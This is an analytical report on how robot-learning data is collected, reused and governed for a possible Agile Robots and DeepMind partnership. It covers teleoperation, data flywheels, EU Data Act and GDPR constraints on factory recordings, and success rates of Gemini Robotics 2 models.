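The first step is to record the job being done properly. An operator steers the robot through the insertion while a computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and, if the arm has the sensors, the forces. All of these need a common clock. If the gripper moves at 50 millimetres per second and the images lag by a tenth of a second, the plug appears 5 millimetres from where the joint readings place it. Franka Robotics' *FRANKA LABS* describes free software for this step. The operator picks a task on a web page and starts steering, one program records all the devices in sync, and another converts the recordings into a standard format for training.

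Someone then selects and labels the recordings. A reviewer throws out runs in which an arm blocked the camera or the operator fumbled, because a network that learns by imitation also copies hesitation and mistakes. Each remaining run gets an instruction in words, such as "push the grey plug into the upper socket", and perhaps marks showing where one step ends and the next begins. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated recordings is useful.

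For training, a program cuts each demonstration into examples, which pair the images and readings from one moment with what the operator did next. At 20 readings a second, a one-minute demonstration yields 1,200 examples, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Engineers usually mix in older recordings, because otherwise the model may get worse at the old plugs as it learns the new one.

Testing takes longer as a model gets better, because failures become rarer. If the old model succeeds in 90 out of 100 attempts and the new one in 95, the difference could easily be chance. The same percentages over 500 attempts each would be fairly convincing, but at one minute per attempt, those 1,000 attempts take almost 17 hours. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which take 50 hours.

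Finally, engineers install the new model on the working robots and keep the old one in case they need it. They use the robots' next failures to decide what to record in the following round. A station that inserts 480 plugs per shift makes 3,000 attempts in just over six shifts, so robots in production can also do some of the testing if the customer can tolerate the failures.

### Five sources of recordings

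The operator in this example is only one possible source of data:

| Source | What a model can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation in a training centre | Correct movements for many tasks | Every hour takes up an operator and a robot |
| Teleoperation at a customer's site | The same movements with the real parts and lighting | It can interrupt production |
| Logs of robots working alone | How often the model fails, and in what conditions | Most of the log repeats what the model can already do |
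| Human corrections after a failure | How to recover from situations the model handles badly | A person has to be available when the robot fails |
| Simulation | Thousands of variations at little cost | Simulated contact and cables behave differently from real ones |

Agile Robots uses most of these. Its *The next evolution in Physical AI* lists data from the production floor, simulation, teleoperation and people. The last two come from what the company calls its data farms. In *Agile Robots launches Agile ONE industrial humanoid* (Demaitre, 2025), Chen describes a "data pyramid" with teleoperation and field data at the base, simulation above it and videos and images at the top. Nvidia has also used a data pyramid for its GR00T robot models, but with web data and human videos at the base and robot recordings at the top. If width stands for quantity, Nvidia's version is more plausible, since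 videos are more plentiful than robot recordings. Chen may have meant that the real recordings matter most.

Agile Robots' job advertisements are more informative. In *Robot Teleoperator*, the company sought people to steer robot arms through picking, sorting and simple assembly, label the recordings and report errors in them, as part of expanding its "global data collection efforts". By April 2026 it had split off a simpler job, advertised in *Robot Operator (m/f/d)*, which offers repetitive teleoperation to people without an engineering background who don't mind doing the same thing for long periods. A company usually creates a job like that once a process has become routine and it needs more workers.

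*GTC in Berlin* (Ciupek, 2026) reports that some of this work takes place in Munich, where Franka arms collect data for AI models. Christa visited Agile Robots' Robot Academy, which is probably one of the data farms. The company hasn't published how many robots are there or how many hours they record. In November 2025 it said it had trained its own model on "one of Europe's largest real-world industrial datasets", but it didn't give the dataset's size.

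In October 2026 the nearby Technical University of Munich opened a robot training centre with around 100 robots in 48 training cells, according to TUM (2026). If each cell produced four usable hours of data a day, the centre would collect about 190 hours daily. Agile Robots' academy could be larger or much smaller than this centre.

Recording at a customer's site is rarer, but Agile Robots does this too, or is about to. Its job advertisement *Intern (m/f/d) Robot Teaching & VLA Data Engineering* is for a student who will steer a "semi-humanoid" robot in a customer's working factory to teach it to pick up workpieces and place them in a fixture. The intern will also check the recordings used to train a VLA. This is the clearest public sign that the first half of the loop exists outside the laboratory. The advertisement doesn't name the customer or the VLA, so the model could be Gemini Robotics,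 Agile Robots' own or someone else's.

The intern will use several recording devices. One is a space mouse, the kind of 3D mouse used in the Stuttgart connector experiment. Another is GELLO, a small replica of the robot arm that the operator moves by hand while the real arm copies it. A third, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), is a handheld gripper with a camera, so the operator doesn't need a robot. Software works out the hand's movements from the images, and a robot with the same gripper can learn from them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has released a low-cost device of this type because teleoperation is expensive and hard to scale.

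Agile Robots' *Working Student (m/f/d) Robot Teaching Solutions & Learning Signal Evaluation* advertises a job testing whether demonstrations "produce learnable behavior". The student fine-tunes VLAs on different sets of recordings, runs them on real robots and in simulation, and compares the results. Together, the advertisements cover recording, review, training and testing, but none mentions sending an improved model back to a customer's robots.

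Agile Robots probably built much of this operation for its own models. In November 2025, four months before the DeepMind announcement, Chen told Demaitre that "models have to be self-trained".

### How much new material a recording contains

Two hundred one-minute demonstrations add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes of recordings. This is a realistic size for a small training set, given how few examples On-Device 2 needs for a new robot. A good operator deliberately varies the demonstrations, for example by moving the door further left, twisting the cable, dimming the light or angling the plug in the gripper.

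A programmed arm that repeats one motion 480 times in an eight-hour shift produces eight hours of recordings, more than twice as much. But a Diana 7 returns to a stored position to within 0.05 millimetres either way, so its path varies by about 0.1 millimetres. The starting positions in the Stuttgart experiment were spread over 20 millimetres, 200 times as much. After the first few cycles, the programmed arm's recordings add almost nothing that could teach a model to deal with a displaced socket.

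The failures are probably the most useful data from the arm's shift. If 1% of cycles go wrong, there are about five failures a shift. But a programmed arm usually stops at a fault and waits for someone to clear it, so the recording shows that something went wrong but not what the arm should have done. If a worker steers the robot through the recovery instead of pulling the plug out by hand, the model gets an example of the right response. The images could also help an embodied reasoning model learn to tell a seated plug from a loose one, though it would hardly need eight hours of images a day.

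For a robot's work to help improve the models, the robot needs a camera with a view of the gripper and the part, a computer that records images and movements together, and a way to get the recordings out of the plant, if the customer permits it. Its work also has to vary, or a person has to steer it when it fails.

This probably excludes most of the company's 20,000 installed solutions. Sacra's *Agile Robots' Industrial Data Moat* is more optimistic, arguing that these solutions offer thousands of chances a day to observe failed grips, missed detections and human interventions. But Agile Robots can learn from these events only if a robot records them.

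Franka's research arms meet the technical conditions much better, but the laboratories that use them own the recordings. The same will presumably be true of the 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids that Agile Robots plans to build in 2027. These are partly for universities and corporate laboratories, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026).

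A small number of suitable robots would be enough to start with. For the partnership, 100 robots that run a learned model would be more useful than thousands of arms that repeat a stored path. If each of the 100 needs five 30-second corrections per shift, together they produce 250 minutes of corrections per shift. That is already more than the 200 demonstrations, and all of it covers situations that the model couldn't handle.

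### Experiments on larger and more varied datasets

The best-known dataset from Franka arms is DROID, from 2024. Researchers at 13 institutions collected it using the same set-up, built around the Franka Panda, the FR3's predecessor. Sacra's *Franka Installed Base Fuels Research* lists 76,000 recorded runs from hundreds of scenes. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that these total 350 hours, recorded by 50 people over 12 months. That averages about 17 seconds per run and seven hours per person. The collectors were not doing this full time, but the total shows how slowly such data accumulates without an organised operation.

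Khazatsky and colleagues tested whether DROID helped with six tasks for which they also had small sets of new demonstrations. They trained networks on the small sets alone, with an older collection from many robots added, and with DROID added. Adding DROID gave results about 20% better on average than adding the older collection. They also compared two DROID subsets of about 7,000 runs each, one from many scenes and one from only 20. The network trained on many scenes did better when the researchers changed the test conditions.

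*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of variety more systematically. The group recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations with the same object in the same place barely helped. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to reach about 90% success on two tasks in new surroundings with new objects.

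These findings support the distinction between the 200 demonstrations and the programmed arm. They also point to a difficulty, because improvement along a power law gets steadily more expensive. Suppose the failure rate E depends on the number of different situations N in the training data as follows:

E = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the task. If b were 0.5, cutting failures from 10% to 1% would take 100 times as many situations, and reaching 0.1% would take 10,000 times as many. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but under any power law, each tenfold cut in failures multiplies the number of situations needed by the same factor. A robot might therefore reach 90% success with relatively few situations, while the last few percentage points, which determine whether a factory can use it, could be out of reach for demonstrations alone.

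In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI reported that it had trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, almost 800 times as much as DROID. The models kept getting better at predicting the right movements for new tasks as the data grew. This suggests that more data would still improve general robot models, although a smaller prediction error doesn't translate directly into a higher success rate.

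### Experiments on learning from failures and corrections

A robot can practise a task instead of relying on more demonstrations. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues had Franka arms attempt a task repeatedly while a program judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. Training made the arms more likely to repeat movements that led to success. When an arm was about to fail, a person took over with a 3D mouse, and the correction became part of the training data.

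Several of the tasks resembled the connector job, such as plugging in a USB connector and inserting a computer memory module. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation alone and worked 1.8 times as fast. These results are much more encouraging for precise insertion than those for VLAs. But the group trained a separate small network for each task, so a new connector would require another practice session.

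Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 model, applied a related idea to a large VLA in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). The VLA trained on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A second network continually estimated how close the robot was to finishing the task. The company used these estimates to label each movement by whether it brought the robot closer to the goal than expected, so the VLA could learn from a failed attempt without copying it. The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

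So a robot can improve by working, but the flywheel also requires that data from one customer improve the robots of another, and the evidence for that is weaker. Both groups measured improvement on the same tasks for which they had collected corrections. If Agile Robots corrects a robot at a car plant, that robot will probably get better at its job, but these experiments don't show whether a robot in an electronics factory will get better as well.

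More data for such research is becoming available. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, has added recordings to its public AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset with labels for errors, disturbances and human interventions. DeepMind can use public data like this without help from Agile Robots, so ordinary recordings become less valuable, while recordings of real production work become more valuable.

### The case for a flywheel

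The main argument for the flywheel is that a factory customer pays for the robot's work and the data is a by-product, whereas the company has to pay for every hour of data from a training centre. In a factory, the robot also encounters scratched housings, reflections and badly placed cables that nobody in a training centre would think of setting up. People step in where the model fails, so the corrections concentrate on its weaknesses.

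This could also give Agile Robots an advantage that competitors can't easily buy, because recordings of a particular carmaker's connectors aren't public, unlike DROID. Rory Sexton, who runs operations at Agile Robots, told Demaitre that customers could eventually use the data they collect to train their own agents. Customers would then share some of the advantage.

A flywheel of this type tends to slow down as the model improves. If a better model halves the number of failures, each robot produces half as many corrections, and the company needs twice as many robots to collect the same number. The plan therefore depends on sales growing at least as fast as the failure rate falls. The first model also has to be good enough to install, because few customers will keep a robot that fails in a third of its attempts just so it can learn from its failures.

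### Narrow tasks, missing forces, different bodies and the cost of operators

Even a robot with a camera and an attentive operator may spend years on one task. A thousand hours of loading the same fixture could make a model excellent at loading that fixture and no better at anything else. Agile Robots can record at many customers' sites and favour plants where the parts change often. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this would work better than recording longer at each site. But the strongest demand, according to Chen, comes from standardised work, from which a model learns the least. Training centres will probably have to supply much of the varied data for some time.

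Missing force data is a more serious problem for the connector job. Potter points out that teleoperators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their demonstrations of delicate work worse. They push too hard or wait until they can see what has happened. A recording without force data may also not show that a plug has caught on the rim.

Agile Robots is better placed than most companies to deal with this because several of its arms and its hand have torque sensors. It is also working on feedback for operators. It advertised for a *(Senior) Robotics Engineer* to assess whether force feedback and touch information improve robot learning, and for a *Working Student (m/f/d) Robotic Teleoperation* to work on software for haptic gloves, which let the wearer feel contact. FACTR, a system presented in a Carnegie Mellon University thesis (Li, 2025), passes the forces on the robot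 back to the operator's controls. During training, it starts with blurred camera images and gradually sharpens them, so that the network learns to use the forces instead of relying on sight. Other researchers have built handheld devices that record forces without a robot.

Force data helps only if the model can take it as input, which Gemini Robotics 1.5 apparently can't. Agile Robots could record the torque in every joint, but a model of that design wouldn't use it. Force sensing may therefore be where the two companies have most to gain from joint development, rather than from exchanging data for models.

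Recordings from one body may also be of limited use on another, and published VLAs usually need fine-tuning for each new set-up. DeepMind's motion transfer reduces this problem, at least when the model already has some data from each robot. Engineers can also convert recorded movements from one body to another. This is called retargeting, and Agile Robots listed it as an essential skill for the senior engineer's job. Handheld grippers avoid part of the problem because the person and the robot use the same gripper. The simplest solution is to record mostly on machines that resemble those in the factory, as the Franka arms in Munich resemble a Diana 7.

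A rough calculation suggests that operators' wages, the last objection to manual data collection, are a smaller obstacle than they might appear, but that collection is slow. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, spoke of its "inherent slowness" and told SiliconANGLE (2026) that gathering enough data takes time even with hundreds of people.

If an operator needs 300 attempts to produce 200 good one-minute demonstrations, and each attempt takes two minutes including time to reset the scene, ten hours of work produce 3 hours and 20 minutes of usable data, or one usable hour for every three worked. At Germany's 2026 minimum wage of €13.90 an hour, the operator's wages come to €139. That is hardly prohibitive even for a small order, though the engineers who check the data and train the model earn much more.

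Matching Generalist's 270,000 hours in the same way would take 810,000 hours of work, or about 500 people for a year. Paying them the minimum wage would cost roughly €11 million. Agile Robots spent about €83 million on research and development in 2024, so it could afford this, but one Franka arm for each operator would add about €18 million, and many tasks need two arms. Companies can save on both wages and arms by recording people instead of robots. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that Chinese firms offer around 20 yuan an hour, or less than $3, to people who record their movements with handheld or wearable devices in factories, shops and homes. This data is far cheaper than anything Agile Robots can record in Munich, but it contains no readings from a robot's joints.

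Corrections in a factory may add little cost, because someone usually has to deal with a failed robot anyway, and steering it through the recovery may take little longer than clearing the fault by hand. The 100 robots in the earlier example would need about four hours of corrections per shift, so two or three people could probably look after all of them, even if several robots failed at once. That estimate assumes each robot needs help only five times a shift. At the 63% success rate of DeepMind's 2025 industrial tests, a robot making 480 attempts would need help about 180 times, and it would be cheaper to let a person do the job.

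## Who may use the data from a customer's factory

Recordings made in a customer's factory can improve the models, but they also show the customer's products, methods and employees. In March 2026 Chen told Wessling and Demaitre that data from deployments helps improve the systems "within the framework of agreed data governance and security standards". He didn't describe these standards or say whether they are terms between Agile Robots and DeepMind, terms with each customer, or both.

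Customers in the EU should learn more than the public about how their data may be used. Under the EU's Data Act, a company that offers a digital service for a connected machine must tell the customer, before they sign a contract, what data it expects to collect, what it will use the data for and whether third parties may use it. Any customer whose recordings might go to DeepMind should therefore learn of that possibility before signing.

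### What a robot with a camera records

| What the recording shows | Who has an interest in it |
|---|---|
| Parts, perhaps for a car not yet on sale | The factory, and the carmaker that ordered them |
| The order of steps, the fixtures and the forces | The factory, whose know-how this is, and DeepMind, whose model has to learn it |
| Cycle times, stoppages and failures | The factory, whose customers could use them to demand lower prices, and the robot maker, which can use them for maintenance |
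| Faces, voices and movements of people nearby | The employees, whose performance the employer could measure |

DeepMind has little use for faces or the time of day, so it can give those up fairly easily. Data about the parts and methods is harder to give up, because a model can't learn to insert a plug from images that don't show the plug.

Recordings of workers correcting a robot are some of the best training data, but they are also personal. They show how quickly and skilfully a worker steered the robot out of a failure, and the employer could identify the worker from the shift roster even if no face appears.

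### The contract that the Data Act requires

Most of the Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Under the Act, the owner or lessee of a machine is the "user", and the company that controls access to the machine's data is the "data holder". The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026), which is guidance without legal force, gives a manufacturer with robots in its factory as an example of a user. The Act also covers images if the camera works as a sensor, as a robot's camera does.

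A data holder may use non-personal data only under a contract with the user. The contract can allow the data to be used to develop new products if it clearly states this purpose. The rule also covers machines sold before the Act applied, so Agile Robots may have to amend older contracts before using data from robots it has already installed.

Even with a contract, the data holder may not use the data to learn about the user's finances, assets or production methods in a way that could weaken the user's market position. It is unclear whether training a shared model could break this rule. The Act's examples are rather different, such as using knowledge of a business's performance against it in price negotiations. But a model that learns one plant's method and then applies it at a competitor's plant might come close to breaking the rule.

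Agile Robots would need further permission to pass recordings to DeepMind. A data holder may give non-personal data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user, so that contract has to cover DeepMind's use. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, reads the Commission's guidance more strictly, as allowing only aggregated data to go to a third party, even if the user agrees. That would rule out most training, which needs individual recordings. However, the Act's introductory recitals state that the parties may agree to make data available to third parties. Unlike the guidance, the recitals are part of the adopted law, so the permissive reading seems stronger.

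Users can normally order a data holder to send their data to a company of their choice, but not to Google. Article 5 of the Act excludes "gatekeepers", the large platform companies that the EU has designated under its Digital Markets Act, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one. Google can still get data through voluntary contracts, perhaps directly with the factory. A VLA in a data centre receives images from the robot and sends back movement commands, which appears to meet the Commission's definition of a "related service". The provider of such a service needs its own contract with the user and can then become a data holder itself.

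The Act also entitles the factory to the raw recordings free of charge. The factory may pass them to another AI developer, but not to help build a competing robot. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials the Data Act*, design requirements for such access apply from September 2026. Agile Robots could probably withhold its labels, because the Act exempts data that results from substantial further investment. Even so, the recordings would give Agile Robots less of an exclusive advantage than they might seem to, because the factory can share them with other developers.

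These rules apply to machines placed on the EU market and to users established in the EU. Recordings from an electronics factory in China would fall under Chinese law instead.

### Trade secrets

The Data Act's trade-secret provisions mainly protect the data holder. If a factory requests data that would reveal how a Diana 7's controller works, Agile Robots can require confidentiality measures and withhold the data until the factory agrees to them. The company can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely.

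Protection for the factory's own secrets depends more on its contracts and on the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The directive protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A plant that lets a supplier copy video without a confidentiality agreement could lose legal protection for the secrets the video shows. A car-parts maker may also have promised a carmaker not to disclose a part's design, and would then need the carmaker's consent to share video that reveals it.

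### Images of workers and the works council

If a recording shows an identifiable person, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies and takes precedence over the Data Act. The factory needs a legal basis for using the images and has to inform its staff. Consent is a weak basis at work, since employees may feel unable to refuse. The factory could instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but it would have to weigh them against the workers' interests and use no more personal data than necessary. It would struggle to show that a model for inserting plugs needs images of workers' faces.

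DeepMind would need its own legal basis to train its models on such images, because it would be using them for its own purposes rather than on the factory's instructions. The GDPR also sets conditions for sending personal data outside the EU, including to Britain or the United States.

In Germany, the works council, which employees elect to represent them, also has a say. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, even if, like a robot's camera, it is there for another purpose. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021 the council has also been able to bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess AI systems.

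A typical agreement might require the employer to delete recordings after a set period and forbid their use in appraisals. Such an agreement can't replace the GDPR, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. These duties fall on the employer, so Agile Robots can't remove them through its own contract. Agile Robots has to wait until the customer and the works council have agreed.

### Changes under negotiation in 2026

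In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR and the Data Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament's position in February, with negotiations to follow. The existing rules therefore still applied in December 2026.

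The member states want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right for people to object. Rudl calls this legal basis shaky. According to Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Even if the proposal becomes law, German employers will still need the works council's agreement, because national labour law requires it.

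The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would let data holders refuse access when there is a high risk of trade secrets reaching countries with weaker protection. This again helps the robot maker more than the factory. A German customer might have the same concern about Agile Robots because the company operates in China, but would have to address it in the contract.

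Austria wants manufacturers to be able to use non-personal product data more easily for AI training, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). That is closer to what the partnership needs. Austria, Germany and Estonia voted against the October position, so Austria probably didn't get all it wanted.

### One recording from a plant to a training run

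Suppose a German car-parts plant uses a Diana 7 to plug cables into door modules. A plug catches on the rim of a socket, and a worker steers the arm through the recovery while a colleague walks past in the background. The resulting 30-second recording could reach DeepMind as follows:

1. **The plant installs the camera.** It needs the works council's agreement and a legal basis under the GDPR, and it has to inform its staff.
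2. **A computer in the plant stores the recording.** If Agile Robots has no access to it, there is no data holder, so the Data Act requires no contract for its use.
3. **Agile Robots downloads the recording.** Its contract with the plant has to allow this and name model development as a purpose. The plant may first need the carmaker's permission to show the part.
4. **Agile Robots blurs the colleague and labels the steps.** Until the blurring is complete, it is handling personal data and needs a legal basis or the plant's instructions. The steering movements may still identify the worker.
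5. **Agile Robots sends the recording to DeepMind.** The plant's contract has to cover this transfer, and Agile Robots should bar DeepMind from passing the recording on. If anyone remains identifiable, the GDPR's rules on transfers apply too.
6. **DeepMind trains a shared model on it.** The plant must have agreed to this use. Permission to improve the plant's own robot would probably not be enough.

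The customer might later withdraw permission to use a recording. DeepMind could delete the recording, but it couldn't easily remove what a model had learned from it without training the model again. The contract should therefore specify what happens to models already trained on the recording.

Agile Robots can skip most of these steps when it records data at its own training centre, because it owns the robots and can choose parts that aren't confidential. It still has to respect its operators' rights.

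### Ways to keep data in the plant

A robot running the large Gemini VLA of 2025 without a break, at about four requests a second, would send about 115,000 sets of images to a data centre in an eight-hour shift, even if none were used for training. With a model that runs on the robot, such as On-Device, the images can stay in the plant. The shared model then can't be trained on data from that plant unless the customer exports some recordings. The customer could export only the corrections. Five 30-second corrections per shift would total two and a half minutes, short enough for a manager to watch before releasing them.

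Filtering does less harm to the shared model. Removing the time of day or blurring a face in the background does almost none. Blurring hands is worse, because a robot that works near people has to recognise hands. Cropping the picture to the gripper hides more of the factory, but it may also hide the bracket that the cable has to pass behind. Filtering doesn't remove the need for a contract, because the Data Act also covers anonymous recordings.

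Another possibility is to train the model on a computer in the plant. DeepMind would have to allow its model weights to be stored there, which it might not want to do. If the trained version stays in the plant, the shared model doesn't improve. In federated learning, each plant sends back only the changes to the weights, and the developer combines them. The shared model can then benefit from recordings that DeepMind never receives, though it often learns less well than it would from the recordings themselves. The method isn't completely private, because researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes in experiments.

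DeepMind or Agile Robots could also keep a separate model for each customer. This is easy to explain to a cautious customer, but it gives up most of the benefit of the flywheel. Suppose ten plants each contribute the same number of different situations, and failures fall with the square root of the number of situations in the training data, as in the earlier illustration. A model trained on one plant's data would then fail about three times as often as one trained on data from all ten. The real difference would probably be smaller, because every copy would start from the same general model and a plant's own recordings are the most relevant to its work.

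Separate models also take more work to maintain, because engineers would have to fine-tune and test each new version DeepMind released again for every customer.

### Teaching a supplier that also serves rivals

A manufacturer might spend months working out how to fit a difficult part, and its robots' recordings could then be used to train a competitor's robots to do the same. Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, another DeepMind partner, so if recordings from a German carmaker's supplier were used to train the shared model, they could improve the robots in Hyundai's plants.

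The main answer is that each customer benefits from the other customers' recordings. In the example with ten plants, each contributes a tenth of the data and gets a model trained on all of it. Most of what the model learns would also be general, such as how to free a plug that has caught on a rim. Engineers who build production lines for several carmakers already take that kind of experience from one customer to the next.

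This answer is more convincing for a small company than for a large one. A carmaker with hundreds of robots could train a good model on its own data, and would contribute far more to a shared model than a supplier with three robots. It might reasonably ask for payment or a lower price, and the Data Act allows users to receive compensation. It could also delay releasing its recordings until the car is on sale, which would protect the design of the part but not the method of fitting it. A company probably has little to lose by sharing recordings of a standard connector that many plants use, but one that has developed an unusual assembly process has good reason to keep recordings of that process to itself.

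## What Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 can do, measured against factory needs

After the partnership began, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. In the two results that matter most for factory work, a pair of Franka arms completed 89.6% of precise insertions, and a humanoid from Apptronik sorted car parts in Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96% success rate. Both figures are far above the 63% that DeepMind measured on industrial tasks in 2025. At one attempt a minute, a 96% success rate would still mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift.

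### Whole-body control

Earlier versions moved only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Version 2 also controls the legs. In Parada's example, someone asks Apptronik's Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

Handling objects is harder for a robot on two legs, because moving its arms or lifting something shifts its centre of gravity. If a 69-kilogram robot holds a 5-kilogram part half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of gravity moves forward by about 3 centimetres, not counting the effect of the outstretched arms. The legs and torso have to compensate. SiliconANGLE reports that version 2 can manage the robot's centre of gravity to reduce the risk of falls.

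The July announcement doesn't explain how the work is split between the VLA and the robot's other software. *CLIFT* (2026), a study that fine-tuned DeepMind's On-Device model for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, describes one way of doing it:

1. The VLA receives pictures from two cameras in the robot's head, along with the positions of the upper-body joints, the tilt of the torso and its height.
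2. For the arms and hands, it outputs a target angle for each joint. For the legs, it outputs only a walking speed and a direction to face.
3. A separate controller, which learned to balance through trial and error, turns these targets into commands for every joint in the body.

The VLA therefore never has to compute where to place a foot. Control of a compliant arm is divided similarly, in that the model sets a target and an impedance controller controls how hard the arm pushes.

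In *CLIFT*, each action chunk lasted 1.6 seconds, and the robot finished the whole chunk before the model computed the next one. A hand moving at 50 millimetres per second travels 80 millimetres in that time without the model reacting to anything new. That is acceptable for carrying a watering can but not for lining up a plug with a socket. Version 2 may use shorter chunks on Apollo 2.

Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster, though the announcement gives no speeds. If a humanoid took three minutes to fetch a part that a person fetches in one, a line that produces a car every minute would need at least three humanoids to replace that person.

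### How ER 2 tracks progress and directs several robots

The new embodied reasoning model, ER 2, is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It can work from continuous video and plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to stop between steps.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 directed tasks better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in three kinds of test: with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot by remote control. The test with a person is a sensible addition because people rarely fail at simple steps, so most of the errors in it must come from the ER model's instructions.

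To measure progress tracking, DeepMind had ER 2 assign each video frame to one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band for 57.4% of frames. That is well above the 20% that random guessing would give if the bands were equally common, but it still means more than two frames in five were wrong. Choosing a neighbouring band may do little harm in a job that takes several minutes.

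The bands are too coarse for the connector job anyway. A plug resting on the rim of the socket is a failure, but it could fall in the same 80–100% complete band as a plug that has clicked into place.

ER 2 did better at finding the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of that size doesn't matter much when the robot is deciding whether to move on to the next door, but it is too large for ending a push when a plug reaches the bottom of its socket. At 50 millimetres per second, the arm's target would move another 48 millimetres, so the force limit in the arm's own controller still has to end the push.

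ER 2 can also direct several robots. Hansen and Xu show Apollo 2 working with Franka's FR3 Duo. In a car plant, a humanoid could bring cables to a station for a pair of fixed arms to plug in, so neither robot would have to do what it is bad at. AgileCore can already coordinate different machines in a fixed order. ER 2 would be more useful when the order changes, for example because the humanoid has brought the wrong cable. DeepMind demonstrated this kind of teamwork but gave no success rate.

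### Adapting On-Device 2 to a new robot

On-Device 2, the VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, is the release that would make it easiest to bring Gemini to more of Agile Robots' machines. The 200 or fewer examples that it typically needs for a new two-armed robot amount to a few hours of data, according to Parada. The results after adaptation are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which compares the model with its predecessor on two robots that neither had trained on before:

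| Robot | Model | Success rate with the least data | Success rate with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101, a low-cost arm | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The new model learned much more from the same amount of data. But even in the best result, the robot failed one attempt in four, so "adapts" here means it can do the tasks fairly often but isn't ready for a customer. The tests were probably also small, since all eight percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 attempts behind each.

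A pair of Diana 7 arms might do better than either of these robots, because DeepMind based On-Device 2 on version 1.5, which was trained on Franka arms, and those are similar to the Diana 7. The Diana 7's precision would also help, since a cheap arm like the SO101 can miss its target even when the model's command is right.

The Agile Hand is a less promising candidate because Google DeepMind lists robots with many degrees of freedom as a known limitation of On-Device 2, along with tasks unlike those in its training data. The model's inputs are text, images and "robot proprioception", meaning the robot's measurements of its own body. These measurements include joint positions and might include joint torques, but DeepMind does not mention forces, so it is unclear whether the model could use Diana 7's torque sensors.

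### Success rates of version 2 by robot and task

The figures for the larger VLA come from DeepMind's charts, as summarised in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The last column converts each rate into failures per eight-hour shift, assuming one attempt a minute, or 480 attempts.

| Robot and end effector | Task | Success rate | Failures in 480 attempts |
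|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a table | 68.4% | 152 |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% | 261 |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% | 114 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a bulb | 92% | 38 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screwing in a bulb | 36% | 307 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% | 269 |
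| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% | 288 |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Using a dustpan | 32% | 326 |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | General picking and placing | 74.2% | 124 |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Sorting various tools into kits | 78.9% | 101 |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% | 50 |

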